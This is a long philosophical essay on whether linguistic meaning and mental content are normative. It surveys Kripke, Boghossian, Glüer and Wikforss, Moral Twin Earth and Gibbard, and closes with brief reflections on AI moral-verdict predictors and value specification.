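Whiting also identifies the norm on "red" with a norm on assertion, which is that people ought not to assert that a thing is red when it is not. Many philosophers accept some norm of this sort. Anti-normativists reply that it governs the act of asserting and doesn't come from the meanings of the words. A witness who nods when a lawyer asks her whether the car was red can break a norm against false assertion without applying the word "red" to anything. This suggests that the norm would apply to assertion even if the meanings of words imposed no norms.

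### The wrong word and the wrong belief

Some normativists look for the "ought" in another kind of correctness, that of using a word in accordance with its meaning. Whiting, who does not share their view, illustrates it with two speakers. Mike mistakes a female fox for a male cat and calls it a "vixen". His statement is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki mistakes a male cat for a female fox and calls it a "vixen". Her statement is false, but she has chosen the right word for what she believes.

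Alan Millar thinks that using a word with a certain meaning is a shared practice, and that anyone who takes part in it is committed to using the word accordingly. Someone who says "arcane" when she means ancient breaks that commitment. *Normativity and correctness*, a reply to Hattiangadi, also distinguishes using a term correctly from applying it truthfully. It argues that the accepted explanations of what words mean are rules that people have to follow to speak the language at all.

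An anti-normativist can reply that if someone regularly uses "arcane" for old things, then she means "ancient" by it. She may confuse people, and she has a reason to change if she wants them to understand her, but she has not broken a rule of her own language. Whiting also advises normativists not to rely on this second kind of correctness.

The distinction is useful even if no "ought" comes with it. In a survey about the nurse who lied to her patient, one respondent might answer "wrong" because he misread the story and thinks she lied to save herself trouble. Another might understand the story and judge that the nurse did nothing wrong, but tick "wrong" by mistake. The survey records the same verdict for both, although the first has a false belief about the case and the second has failed to express his belief.

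### What Kripke meant by "should"

Verheggen agrees with the anti-normativists that meaning gives speakers only hypothetical prescriptions, but she thinks these prescriptions are essential to meaning, whereas advice about umbrellas is not essential to rain. Someone who doesn't mind getting wet can ignore the rain, and it is still raining. But a speaker can't be indifferent to what she means by "rain". If she wants to tell the truth, she should say "It is raining" only when it is, and if she wants to deceive somebody about the weather, she needs to take account of the same condition to say something false. Verheggen argues that if no such prescription applied to the speaker, she would not mean rain by the word.

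The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a doubt about this. A speaker might want only to say something meaningful, without caring whether it was true, and it is unclear what the correctness condition would then require her to do. Also, if a speaker must be subject to such a prescription to mean rain by "rain", then Verheggen has described a condition for meaning rain, and it is not obvious that this condition should count as a norm. She does not object to calling the norms "constitutive", which brings her view much closer to that of the anti-normativists.

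Her view may still be close to Kripke's. The "should" on page 37 depends on Jones's intention to accord with his past meaning. In a seminar at the City University of New York in 2021, Kripke said that he had been thinking only of hypothetical prescriptions, according to Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who attended it (*Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He is easy to read as making a stronger claim than he needed because, as Liebesman points out, he moved freely between what a speaker should say, must write, ought to do and is justified in answering.

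If so, much of the criticism of categorical semantic duties was aimed at a view Kripke didn't hold, but his objection to dispositionalism also becomes weaker. Hattiangadi thinks categorical duties would have given the sceptic a powerful argument, modelled on G. E. Moore's argument that no description of natural facts settles what is good. The sceptic could argue in the same way that no description of natural facts settles what a word means. Liebesman doubts that this argument would be powerful, because Moore's argument is controversial in ethics and shows at most that two concepts differ. Facts about meaning could also imply facts about what people ought to do without being normative themselves.

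A dispositionalist has much less trouble with hypothetical prescriptions. If meaning addition by "plus" were a disposition to give sums, then Jones should give the sum whenever he wanted to keep to what he had meant. The theory yields wrong prescriptions only when it assigns the wrong function to a speaker's word, which is the error problem again. For example, Smith regularly forgets to carry, so the theory implies that he should answer "28" to 19 + 19 if he wants to keep to his past meaning.

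### Mistakes without an ought

Jerry Fodor, Wikforss and Hattiangadi hold that the error problem does not depend on normativism. They think that a theory of meaning that leaves no room for mistakes is false, even if meaning has no consequences for what anybody ought to say. Kripke's "boil down" remark suggests that he disagreed.

We can test the claim by assuming that normativism is true and seeing whether this helps to find the mistake. Suppose that Smith has a strict duty to apply "+" correctly. On the simple dispositional theory, his answer "28" is correct, so he has done his duty. We can say that he ought to have answered "38" only if we already know that his "+" stands for addition. The "ought" in the third step of Boghossian's argument applies to whatever extension the word is given in the second step, so adding a norm to a theory that gives a word the wrong extension will not reveal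 the mistake.

Part of Kripke's text fits this too. On page 24, he asks whether dispositionalism isn't "simply an equation of performance and correctness", and he imagines a sign, "*", by which he means no function at all. He might still be disposed to give a definite answer whenever someone asked him for m * n. Liebesman suggests we think of this as a thorough and consistent tic. The answers would be as regular as his answers to sums, but none of them would be right or wrong. A dispositionalist can reply, as Liebesman notes, that a tic is not a disposition to *use* a sign. Whether or not that reply succeeds, "right" and "wrong" in this example need mean no more than true and false.

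Ginsborg raises the most serious challenge to the independence claim. She imagines a dispositionalist who says that Jones means addition because he has a disposition to give sums, and that other dispositions interfere with it when he is tired. Hattiangadi replies that this dispositionalist can't pick out the disposition that determines what Jones means without assuming what he means. Ginsborg asks why the dispositionalist should need to. The sceptic wanted a fact that amounts to meaning addition, and the dispositionalist has named it. Her answer isn't circular either, because it mentions addition but not *meaning* addition.

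Ginsborg suspects that Kripke wanted more than this, and that he wanted the disposition described in a way that would let someone who had never heard of addition learn which answers to give. She thinks he wanted this because he believed that meaning must guide speakers in what they ought to say. Hattiangadi rejects that belief, so Ginsborg concludes that Hattiangadi has no reason to accept the objection from mistakes.

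This is persuasive about Jones, who gives the sum except when he is tired, but less so about Smith, who forgets to carry even when he is fresh. If the dispositionalist says that Smith has a disposition to add and a bad habit that interferes with it, we can fairly ask why this description is right. Asking this doesn't require thinking that meaning guides anybody or that Smith has any duties. The question is only why "28" is false when he says it. Ginsborg suggests that adding is the more natural candidate, but this, like Lewis's proposal, relies on more than the speaker's dispositions.

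So the claim still holds, in a narrower form. Without normativism, a critic can't demand that Smith be able to justify his answers by pointing to what he means, or that a description of his dispositions should teach addition to a beginner. She can still demand that the theory assign his "+" an extension that his answers sometimes fail to match.

Norms might still be part of the solution. Ginsborg thinks that some uses of a word are appropriate in a basic sense that doesn't depend on the word's already having a meaning. A child who has learned "green" from a few samples calls a new green thing "green", and both she and her teacher can see this as fitting how the word was used before. Ginsborg proposes that "green" has its meaning partly because speakers take their uses to be appropriate in this way. If she is right, a dispositional theory that leaves out such attitudes cannot explain meaning.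 But her proposal is about how to repair the theory, and we could already see without it that the theory was wrong about Smith.

The same reasoning applies to the verdicts about the nurse. If "wrong" has an extension, the people who were mistaken about her act said something false, but they need not have broken any duty that comes with speaking English. A program that accurately predicts their answers will repeat those false verdicts, even if the anti-normativists are entirely right.

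## Are thoughts and concepts normative even if words are not?

An English speaker who judges that the nurse acted wrongly and a French speaker who judges that she "a mal agi" may be having the same thought, and either could have it without saying anything. People think with moral concepts, whatever words express them, so the concept of wrongness might come with duties even if the word "wrong" does not. The *content* of a thought is what the thought represents as being the case, such as that the nurse acted wrongly. Concepts make up contents roughly as words make up sentences.

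One of the objections to duties about how to use words also looks weaker for thoughts. A speaker can call a blue scarf "green" to mislead somebody, but she can't decide in the same way to believe it is green.

### A norm on belief

In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) gave up the claim that linguistic meaning is normative but kept a norm for belief. He wrote that the normativity thesis has "no plausibility whatever" for linguistic meaning, which yields only hypothetical oughts, because a person can knowingly assert something false and still be making an assertion. He argued that belief is different because aiming at the truth is part of what makes a state a belief, so people ought to believe only what is true, whatever they want.

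His argument starts from correctness, as his 1989 argument about "green" did. Nobody knows whether George Mallory reached the summit of Everest before he died there in 1924. It is correct to believe that he did if and only if he did. We might infer two things from this:

1. People ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if he did.
2. If Mallory reached the summit, people ought to believe that he did.

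Boghossian accepts only the first claim. If the second applied to every truth, people would have to believe all of them, which is as impossible as calling every green thing "green".

The "ought" here is *objective*: it depends on the facts, not on a person's evidence. In his 2005 paper *Is Meaning Normative?*, Boghossian gives the example of a traveller who sensibly books the cheaper of two flights, which a strike then cancels. In the objective sense, she should have taken the other flight, although she could not have known that. Similarly, if Mallory faked his ascent, people ought not to believe that he made it, even if they have excellent evidence that he did.

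Allan Gibbard, whose work Boghossian was discussing, thought that such an "ought" would make every fact normative. If "Mallory reached the summit" implies something about what people ought to believe, or even what they may believe, then it seems to be normative itself, which is absurd. Boghossian replied that whether a claim is normative depends on what someone has to understand to grasp it, rather than on what it implies. "Snow is white" implies "snow is white or grass is green", but a person can understand the first sentence without having the concept of grass. She can understand what it is to reach a summit without any idea of what people ought to believe. But he thought she could not understand what it is for someone to *believe* that Mallory reached the summit without knowing that the person ought to believe it only if it is true.

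Anti-normativists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a belief only needs a content that is true or false. People want true beliefs, largely because they help people get other things they want, which would explain why a false belief seems like a failure.

In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian later settled on the weaker claim that calling a belief incorrect implies that it is defective, even if the believer had good evidence and did everything she should have done. This is an evaluation of the belief, not an instruction to the believer. He thinks his view of "correct" partly explains why some readers have counted him as a supporter of the normativity of meaning and others as an opponent. The weaker claim is easier to accept, but it would take a further argument to derive from it a duty to believe only the truth.

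### From belief to content

Even if belief is normative, it doesn't follow that content is, because other states have contents too. In Boghossian's example from 2003, Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next President. Someone else might believe that Gore will be, and a third person might only consider the idea. The content is much the same in each case, but only the believer has made a mistake if Gore loses. If the norm came from the content, we would expect to find it in all three.

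Boghossian saw one way around this. Content would be normative if people could understand what a content is only by understanding belief, and could understand belief only by understanding a norm. He offered some evidence that understanding content requires understanding belief. We can imagine a creature that has beliefs but no desires much more easily than one that has desires but no beliefs. A person can want it to snow only if she believes that it isn't snowing, or is unsure whether it is. Lars, who lives in Aarhus, may say that he wants to live there, but Boghossian takes him to be expressing satisfaction with his choice. Being glad or angry that someone won an election also involves believing that he won. The difficult case is merely entertaining a thought, and in 2003 Boghossian left the question open.

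There is some evidence against the claim about desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in developmental psychology suggesting that children acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief. A defender could say that young children have only a simpler concept of desire, but would then have to explain what it lacks. The entry also points out that Boghossian's proposal implies that philosophers who deny that content is normative either don't understand what content is or mean something else by it, which is hard to believe of people who have spent years writing about content.

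By 2005 Boghossian thought that even if this route worked, it would lead to an "uninteresting" thesis. The best reason to put belief first came from naturalistic theories of content, which explain what a mental symbol represents by the conditions in which a thinker would believe a sentence containing it. Someone who rejects those theories loses that reason for thinking content is normative, so she can't use the normativity of content to refute them. In his later essay, he traces the norms to belief, because different attitudes with the same content are subject to different norms, or to none. The norms therefore more plausibly come from the attitudes than from their content.

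### Norms that come too late

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, reject the norm on belief as well. They accept that contents have correctness conditions but call this fact "normatively innocent". Their main argument about belief is that a norm of truth could not guide anybody.

Suppose a shopper wonders whether a scarf is green and tries to apply the rule that she should believe it is green if and only if it is. She first has to find out whether it is green. But once she has done that, she already believes that it is or that it isn't, so the rule can no longer influence her. The rule would also seem to her to support whatever she had concluded. If she judges under a yellow lamp that a blue scarf is green, then as far as she can tell, the rule requires her to believe that it is green. A rule about taking an umbrella when it rains can guide a person because she can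 see that it is raining before she picks up the umbrella.

Boghossian had already offered a reply in his 2005 paper. Stock traders try to buy low and sell high, although nobody can directly see that a price is low compared with what it will be later. They follow this rule by following others, based on company accounts or past prices. In the same way, he thinks, people follow the norm of truth by believing what their evidence supports.

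This seems a good account of how someone could comply with the norm of truth, but it implies that only the rules about evidence guide what they believe. The norm would then explain why people ought to follow their evidence rather than, say, believe whatever is most comforting. An anti-normativist can give a similar explanation without the norm. People may follow their evidence because they want to know how things are, just as traders follow their rules because they want to make money.

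Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objected that Glüer and Wikforss had confused the norm's condition, that the scarf *is* green, with the shopper's belief that it is. Glüer and Wikforss denied this in their reply, *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010). They agreed that the norm's condition concerns only the scarf's colour, but argued that the norm can affect what the shopper believes only through what she takes that colour to be.

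In *The No Guidance Argument*, Steglich-Petersen (2013) answered that Glüer and Wikforss had too narrow a view of how a norm can influence behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has suggested elsewhere that it is enough if some causal mechanism links the norm to differences in what people come to believe. For example, someone who accepts the norm might get into the habit of taking scarves to the window. Glüer and Wikforss respond that a causal link can be of the wrong kind. A man might be so nervous about breaking the norm that his nerves happen to sharpen his eyesight. His beliefs would become more accurate because he accepts the norm, but he wouldn't be following it.

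*Believing for truth and the model of epistemic guidance* rejects the assumption that guidance works by inference from a rule, partly because of empirical findings about how people form beliefs. It proposes instead that guidance consists in being responsive to reasons. This account fits the shopper who goes to the window better than one in which she consults a rule. But it makes the dispute harder to settle, because both sides agree that she responds to what she sees and disagree about whether she is obeying a norm when she does.

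Glüer and Wikforss do seem to have shown that nobody can use the norm of truth to decide what to believe. This counts against the norm only if a genuine norm has to be usable in that way, and Boghossian's example of the traveller suggests that we sometimes say "should" even when the norm involved can't be used to make the decision.

### A fox that nobody believes in

Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi raised a different problem in 2007, about truths that stop being true once someone believes them. Suppose it is true that *there is a fox in the garden and nobody believes that there is*. If people ought to believe something if and only if it is true, the gardener ought to believe this. But if she did, she would believe that there is a fox in the garden, which would make the whole claim false. The norm would therefore require her to believe a truth that she could not believe while it was true.

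This is worse than the problem of having too many truths to believe. Limiting the norm to questions a person considers, as Ralph Wedgwood proposed, might solve that problem. But the gardener can consider whether there is a fox that nobody believes in, and she still can't have a true belief that there is one.

Boghossian's norm avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to believe any particular truth. Bykvist and Hattiangadi think it is too weak because, like Whiting's early norm on words, it doesn't forbid mistakes.

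A normativist can repair this by saying, as Whiting does, that people *may* believe something if and only if it is true. This forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe in the fox. The gardener may then believe that there is a fox nobody believes in, but only until she believes it, which is odd but doesn't give her an impossible duty.

The remaining objection is that a permission explains too little. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) consider how someone deliberates about what to believe. When the gardener asks herself whether to believe that there is a fox, her question immediately becomes whether there is one. Some normativists think that the norm of truth explains this. But if the norm only permits her to believe it, she could conclude that there is a fox and still wonder whether to believe it, which isn't how belief works.

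Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Benjamin Jarvis, applies the "ought" to the belief rather than the believer. A map ought to show the coastline correctly because that is what maps are for, but the map has no duty to do so. If beliefs ought to be true in this sense, then neither the fox nor the argument about guidance is a problem, because nobody has to follow an instruction. This is probably the normativist's best reply. It also brings the view close to the claim that beliefs have a function, which many naturalists would accept.

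### Rules that would need thoughts already

The norms above apply to beliefs that already have contents. Other normativists think that rules give thoughts their contents. For example, to have the concept *not* might be to follow a rule against accepting both that it was snowing at a particular time and place and that it wasn't.

Glüer and Wikforss reply with a version of the regress that threatened rules for words. Accepting a rule, or intending to conform to it, is itself a state with content, and that content would have to come from following another rule. This regress is harder to stop than the one for words. A child might follow a rule for using "green" because she can already think about colours, but she has no earlier thoughts to rely on when following the rules that give thoughts their content.

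The normativist might say instead that a thinker can follow a rule without accepting or intending anything. Then it is unclear what the rule adds to the fact that her thinking regularly fits it. Glüer and Wikforss call this a "dilemma of regress and idleness". *Rules Regresses* assesses the argument premise by premise and finds the situation a little more complicated.

Boghossian has described a similar regress, which affects even people who already have thoughts. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, sets it out with a rule about answering email:

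1. A woman intends to answer any email as soon as she receives it.
2. She notices that she has just received one.
3. She infers that she should answer it now.
4. But inferring, according to Boghossian, is itself following a rule, such as "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'".
5. To apply that rule she would have to make another inference, which would require another rule.

Miller would stop the regress by denying that the person following the rule infers anything. Her intention and her observation cause her to answer, in a way that depends on training and custom. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because she seems to treat them as supporting her answer, not just causing it. He prefers Crispin Wright's idea that people can infer without following a rule of inference. This is plausible, since most people who reason well have never considered any such rule. But it explains only how someone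 who already has thoughts can follow a rule, not how following rules could produce the first thoughts.

Reiland also argues that philosophers have wrongly put the same demand on theories of word meaning and theories of thought content. People speak intentionally, so a theory of what their words mean should explain how the meaning guides them. But representing something as a table can't always be an intentional action, because acting intentionally already involves representing things. If he is right, a theory of content doesn't have to meet Kripke's justification condition. It still has to meet the extension condition, so a dispositional theory of content faces the error problem.

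A normativist could also say that rules govern thought without anyone following them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such rules to the laws of a state, which bind citizens who don't accept them, and to ice hockey's rule against spearing, which applies even to players who deliberately spear their opponents. Those rules do apply to people who aren't following them, but people who already had thoughts made them. A rule that gave all thoughts their contents would need some other origin, such as natural selection, and it might then not count as a rule.

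Ginsborg's proposal that speakers take their uses of "green" to be appropriate before the word has a meaning might help here. Reiland thinks it works better for concepts than for words, because people can misuse a word on purpose but not a concept. He also reports two objections. The sceptic can ask why a thinker takes her response to be *correct* and not *quorrect*, which matches "correct" until some future time. And someone who mistakes a table-like sculpture for a table also takes her response to be appropriate, so it isn't clear what makes that response a mistake. The same problem arises for the people who judged the nurse, since those who called her act wrong and those who did not presumably all thought that their answers fitted the case.

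### What having a concept requires

People can misuse a word, as when someone says "arcane" to mean ancient, because the word has a meaning apart from how they use it. It is harder to see how anyone could misuse a concept. If a speaker reasons in every way as though she were thinking about what is ancient, the natural conclusion is that she has the concept *ancient*, not that she has the concept *arcane* and misuses it. A normativist can appeal to Tyler Burge's argument that a person may have a concept she only partly understands if she defers to how her community uses the word. Glüer and Wikforss reply in their encyclopedia entry that deferring is optional, since someone who deferred to nobody would still have concepts.

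A normativist about content would say that a system has the concept *wrong* only if its states are subject to a norm, so that something is amiss with them when they are false. An anti-normativist requires the system to have states that are true if an act is wrong and false if it isn't, but doesn't require it to have a duty to get them right or any interest in doing so.

Suppose a verdict predictor reads the second wording of the nurse's story, under which most people don't call her act wrong, and answers "not wrong". Its training penalized it for failing to match people's answers. If matching them is the norm that applies to it, its state seems to represent what most people would say, and the state is true. But the state might instead represent that the nurse did nothing wrong, and then it is false if she acted wrongly. Normativists and anti-normativists both have to say which of these the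 state represents. Adding that the state ought to be true doesn't help them decide, because it ought to be true on both interpretations.

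## Are moral words a special case?

Calling the nurse's lie wrong means saying that she ought not to have told it, whereas calling a scarf green doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. This difference does not by itself support normativism, because the "ought" in "wrong" concerns what the nurse did, while normativism concerns what speakers do with their words.

### Two oughts about one lie

Suppose a colleague says of the nurse, "What she did was wrong." Two claims about what people ought to do are now easy to confuse:

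- The *semantic duty*: the colleague ought to apply "wrong" to the lie only if it was wrong.
- The *moral ought*: the nurse ought not to have told the lie.

The semantic duty, if it exists, binds anyone who means wrong by "wrong", and there is a matching duty for "green". The moral duty has no counterpart for "green", and it binds the nurse whatever language she speaks, even if nobody discusses what she did. If her lie was wrong, she broke the moral duty but not the semantic one, because she never used the word "wrong". A colleague who protects her by saying "She did nothing wrong" would break the semantic duty.

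Anti-normativists about meaning can accept the moral ought. They can say that "wrong" applies correctly to an act only if the act ought not to be done, just as "green" applies correctly to a thing only if the thing is green. The "ought" appears in this condition because of what the word is about. That the colleague uses "wrong" to mean wrong doesn't imply anything about what he or the nurse should do. To reach a conclusion about that, we have to add that the lie was wrong, and the conclusion is then about lying to patients, not about speaking English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norms in this debate must have a purely semantic source, but the duty not to lie to patients comes from morality.

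Moral words also have a *practical role*. People who judge that they ought to do something are usually inclined to do it. In an example from Pekka Väyrynen, a speaker who asserts "I ought to eat more iron" shows that she is motivated to eat more iron or committed to doing so. Most philosophers who study moral language treat this role as part of what the words mean. Väyrynen asks whether the role might instead come from how people use the words in conversation. If it is part of the meaning, the acts that people call wrong may not be enough to settle what they mean by "wrong".

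### The missionary's translation

R. M. Hare gave the best-known argument for this in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Baker retells it in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals whose language happens to contain words that sound like "good" and "bad". The islanders call enslaving rivals and collecting skulls "good", and being humble or forgiving enemies "bad". But like the missionary, they recommend, choose and reward what they call "good".

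Most readers think that the islanders' word "good" means good and that the islanders have terrible views about what is good, even though we would translate it as "bad" if we went by the things they apply it to. We treat other words differently. If the islanders called everything green "red" and everything red "green", we would conclude that they had swapped the words, not that they were wrong about colours.

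Hare took the case to support *expressivism*, on which moral words express attitudes or prescriptions instead of describing things. Baker mentions another possible explanation, that it may be more charitable to credit the islanders with false beliefs about what is good than to suppose that they pursue what they think bad. This leaves open how beliefs so far from the truth could be about goodness at all.

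### Two planets that say "wrong"

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts, have an alternative to Hare's view. Some hold that "right" works like "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets called their liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people were responding to when they used it. Similarly, "right" might refer to whatever property of actions causes people to call them right. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this view to Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton.

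Horgan and Timmons had already proposed a test for it in 1991. They suppose that social scientists on Earth discover that a consequentialist property governs people's use of "right" and "wrong", so that people call an act right when its results are good enough. On Moral Twin Earth, the governing property is deontological, meaning that it concerns duties. Both peoples usually give what they call right and wrong overriding importance in deciding what to do, and both punish what they call wrong. When the two peoples meet, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling discuss whether it would be right to kill one person to save five. The Earthling says that it would, and the Twin Earthling says that it would not.

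If "right" works like "water", both speakers have said something true, and they disagree no more than two people who call different liquids "water". But they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons think that adopting this theory of reference turns moral realism into relativism, since each community's moral views would be true in its own sense of the words.

The case raises a problem that carelessness doesn't explain. Suppose nobody on either planet misreads a story, gets tired or contradicts himself, so each community's verdicts follow a perfectly regular pattern. If the two communities are disagreeing about the same thing, at least one of those patterns includes false verdicts, and cleaning up the data would not remove them.

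Suppose instead that people in a community called an act wrong exactly when it was wrong. This would still not settle which concept they had, because different concepts can pick out the same thing. *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair, 2017) gives the example of *German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945* and *most evil individual of the 20th century*. Somebody could sort acts by a rule that happened to cover all and only the wrong ones, without thinking of any of them as wrong. Perfectly accurate verdicts would therefore give us the extension of "wrong" but would not show that the people who gave them were making moral judgments.

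### Reference from practical role

In *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood proposed that the practical role of a moral word determines what it refers to. Like Båve's account of "and", which ties the concept of conjunction to certain inferences, his proposal holds that a concept gets its content from its place in a person's thinking. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gives Wedgwood's first suggestion for the role of "wrong", which is that someone who judges that an act is wrong goes on to judge that not doing it is better, all things considered. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling both reason this way, so their words refer to the same property even though they apply them to different acts.

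It is not obvious how a habit of reasoning could pick out a property. Williams has an explanation, for which he uses a role involving blame. The citizens of Utilitas blame people who could have produced more pleasure than they did, and the citizens of Kantopia blame people whose actions they could not will as a general law. In both places, judging that someone's act has a certain feature, W, makes a citizen blame him for it unless he had an excuse. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

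1. The correct interpretation of a person's thoughts is the one on which she responds best to the reasons she has.
2. Wrongdoing gives people a reason to blame the person who did it.
3. So the citizens' blame makes most sense if they are thinking of acts as wrong.
4. So W refers to wrongness in both places.

Williams assumes, for the sake of example, that Kant was right about which acts are wrong. On that assumption, the people of Kantopia are mostly right and the people of Utilitas are often mistaken. A utilitarian could make the same argument and reach the opposite verdict on the two cities.

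The first step also bears on quus-like rules. Suppose someone has seen five hundred emeralds, all green, and expects the rest to be the same. We could read her as expecting them to be *grue*, which means green if first observed before a certain date and blue if first observed after it. But if her evidence is a reason to think all emeralds are green, and no reason to think they are all grue, she makes more sense if her thought is about green.

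This account allows for the systematic mistakes that the simple dispositional theory rules out, because the verdicts do not fix the reference. But working out the reference requires a moral premise. Someone who didn't know whether people deserve blame for killing one to save five could not find out by applying Williams's theory to the citizens of either city.

Other philosophers doubt that a practical role can determine what a moral word refers to. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, argue that on one reading of Wedgwood, the competence he requires of speakers doesn't justify assigning any normative property to their word. Sinclair thinks that moral concepts get their content from their role, including their links to desire-like states, but that this role doesn't make them refer to properties in the world. He concludes that moral judgments are a kind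 of motivating state, not beliefs about how things are. On his view, "wrong" doesn't have an extension in the way "green" does, and it becomes unclear what a mistaken verdict would be mistaken about.

Some realists may need a proposal like Wedgwood's anyway. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) discuss Matti Eklund's claim that anyone who thinks reality itself favours some ways of valuing actions over others must hold that practical role fixes reference. Otherwise two communities with incompatible norms might both be right, because each would be talking about a different property.

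### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

The case against treating "right" like "water" depends on the impression that people on the two planets disagree. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, realists usually either try to explain that impression away or look for an account of moral language that avoids the problem.

Janice Dowell takes the first course. As Daniel Muñoz reports, she thinks that intuitions about what the Twin Earthlings' words mean have "no probative value". Knowing English makes us fairly good judges of what English words mean, but nobody has ever spoken the Twin Earthlings' language. Jorn Sonderholm has also tried to debunk the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons have defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

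David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell think that two people can really disagree while using a word in different senses, because they may be disputing how the word should be used. This seems the most promising reply. If an Earthling and a Twin Earthling stood beside the same railway switch, one would try to pull it and the other would try to stop her. They would be in conflict over what to do even if their words referred to different properties. But the reply explains this conflict by how both speakers use "right" to decide what to do. A realist who gives this reply can keep their theory of reference, but has to accept that it leaves out much of what the speakers are arguing about.

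*Good on Twin Earth* (2014), by contrast, denies that moral words are natural kind terms. It agrees that they are much like "water" in that people use them to try to refer to something and they are hard to define. But it treats the definition of "good" as something to be discovered, which people's current use of the word does not settle. This makes it easier to see how people with different standards could still be talking to each other.

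*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, a later paper, applies a similar test to concepts within a single mind instead of disagreement between communities. It finds that causal theories have trouble with this test too. If that is right, Dowell's doubts about foreign words are not enough to defend the causal theory.

### Is "means" like "wrong"?

Anti-normativists can say that "wrong" has an "ought" in its content and "means" does not. Gibbard (2012) disagreed about "means". *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) had already suggested that the concept of meaning is puzzling in the same way as ethical concepts, because claims about it don't translate easily into the terms of empirical science. A review of *Meaning and Normativity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews separates two versions of Gibbard's view. The weak version is that claims about meaning imply claims about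 what people ought to accept. For example, the meanings of "Snow is white" and "Nothing is white" imply that someone who ought to accept one sentence ought to reject the other. The strong version is that we can define meaning fully in normative and naturalistic terms, and that any acceptable definition must include an "ought".

For Gibbard, then, the semantic duty is part of the meaning of "means", much as the moral ought is part of the meaning of "wrong". As an expressivist, he thinks that "ought" expresses a plan, so to say that Jones means plus is partly to plan which sentences to accept if one were Jones. Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, takes this to imply that someone with the right kind of plan ought to go on with plus rather than quus.

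Gibbard's main argument concerns two philosophers, Jerry and Tyler. Jerry thinks a speaker's own dispositions determine what she means, and Tyler thinks her community's do. Jenny applies "green" only to green things, while the people around her are disposed to apply it to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Jerry says her word means green, and Tyler says it means grue. They agree about everyone's dispositions but still seem to disagree about something, just as two people can agree on all the facts about a lie and disagree about whether it was wrong.

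Baker replies that many ordinary words are like this. People can know everything about how a human being develops and still disagree about when a person begins to exist, or know everything about the Pope's life and still disagree about whether he is a bachelor. Baker then applies Hare's test. Suppose an islander says that Jenny's "green" means red, although nobody, including her, ever applies it to red things. We would think that he was using "means" for something else, not that he had shocking views about meaning in the way that the other islanders had shocking views about goodness.

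According to Baker, a theory of meaning must largely explain why people speak as they do, while a theory of goodness can condemn nearly everything people do. This is a good objection to Gibbard's argument, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. Baker allows that meaning might be normative if a word means whatever makes its speaker's use of it most rational. Jerry and Tyler would then be arguing about which of Jenny's failings would be more irrational. This view is close to Williams's and keeps the link between what people mean and what they say.

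### A predictor that does nothing with its verdicts

After a year on the island, the missionary may be able to predict perfectly what the islanders will call "good" without adopting their values. He still thinks that collecting skulls is bad, and his predictions affect how he talks to the islanders but not what he admires.

A verdict predictor may be in a similar position, except that it need not have moral views of its own. When it labels the nurse's lie "wrong", its other behavior need not depend on that label. For example, the same program might write the lie if somebody asked it for a comforting message to the patient.

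This does not prove that the predictor lacks the concept of wrongness. Williams claims that having the right practical role is sufficient for a concept to refer to wrongness, but he doesn't claim that it is necessary. A man who has stopped caring about morality can still know that a theft was wrong. But he learned the word from people who blamed and forgave him, and he can probably remember caring. The evidence that the predictor has the concept is mostly the pattern of its labels, which fits the concept *what people here call wrong* at least as well as the concept *wrong*.

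Engineers could give the labels a practical role by connecting the predictor to a system that refuses to do anything labelled "wrong". This probably wouldn't count as judging in Williams's sense, since a filter doesn't blame anybody or weigh one act against another. Even if it did, the connection wouldn't change the labels. Filters trained in Utilitas and Kantopia would still label killing one to save five differently, so one would block it and the other would allow it.

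*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that when two planets apply "ought" to different acts, the deepest problem is about action, not truth or reference. A visitor who knew exactly which acts each planet's "ought" covered could still wonder which "ought" to follow.

### From what people say to what they should do

A predictor's designers may want it to show how a machine ought to behave, as well as record what people say. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap*, first released in December 2025, that it cannot. He criticizes any attempt to capture human values in a fixed object, such as a scoring rule or a list of principles, and then train an AI system to fit it. He combines three objections, one of which comes from David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never imply a conclusion about what ought to be.

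Spizzirri applies this to records of people's choices. Someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim. She may also be copying her friends, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system's later behaviour. The record is the same in every case. Spizzirri says that no further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity, because what people chose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

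His examples do not support that conclusion. Whether someone was copying her friends or had misread the question is a matter of fact that more data can help settle. Researchers could ask her again in private, or check whether she can retell the story. If most people who saw both wordings of the nurse's story took back one of their answers, that would be evidence that the wording had misled them. None of this would logically prove what they meant, but people rarely learn what others mean that way.

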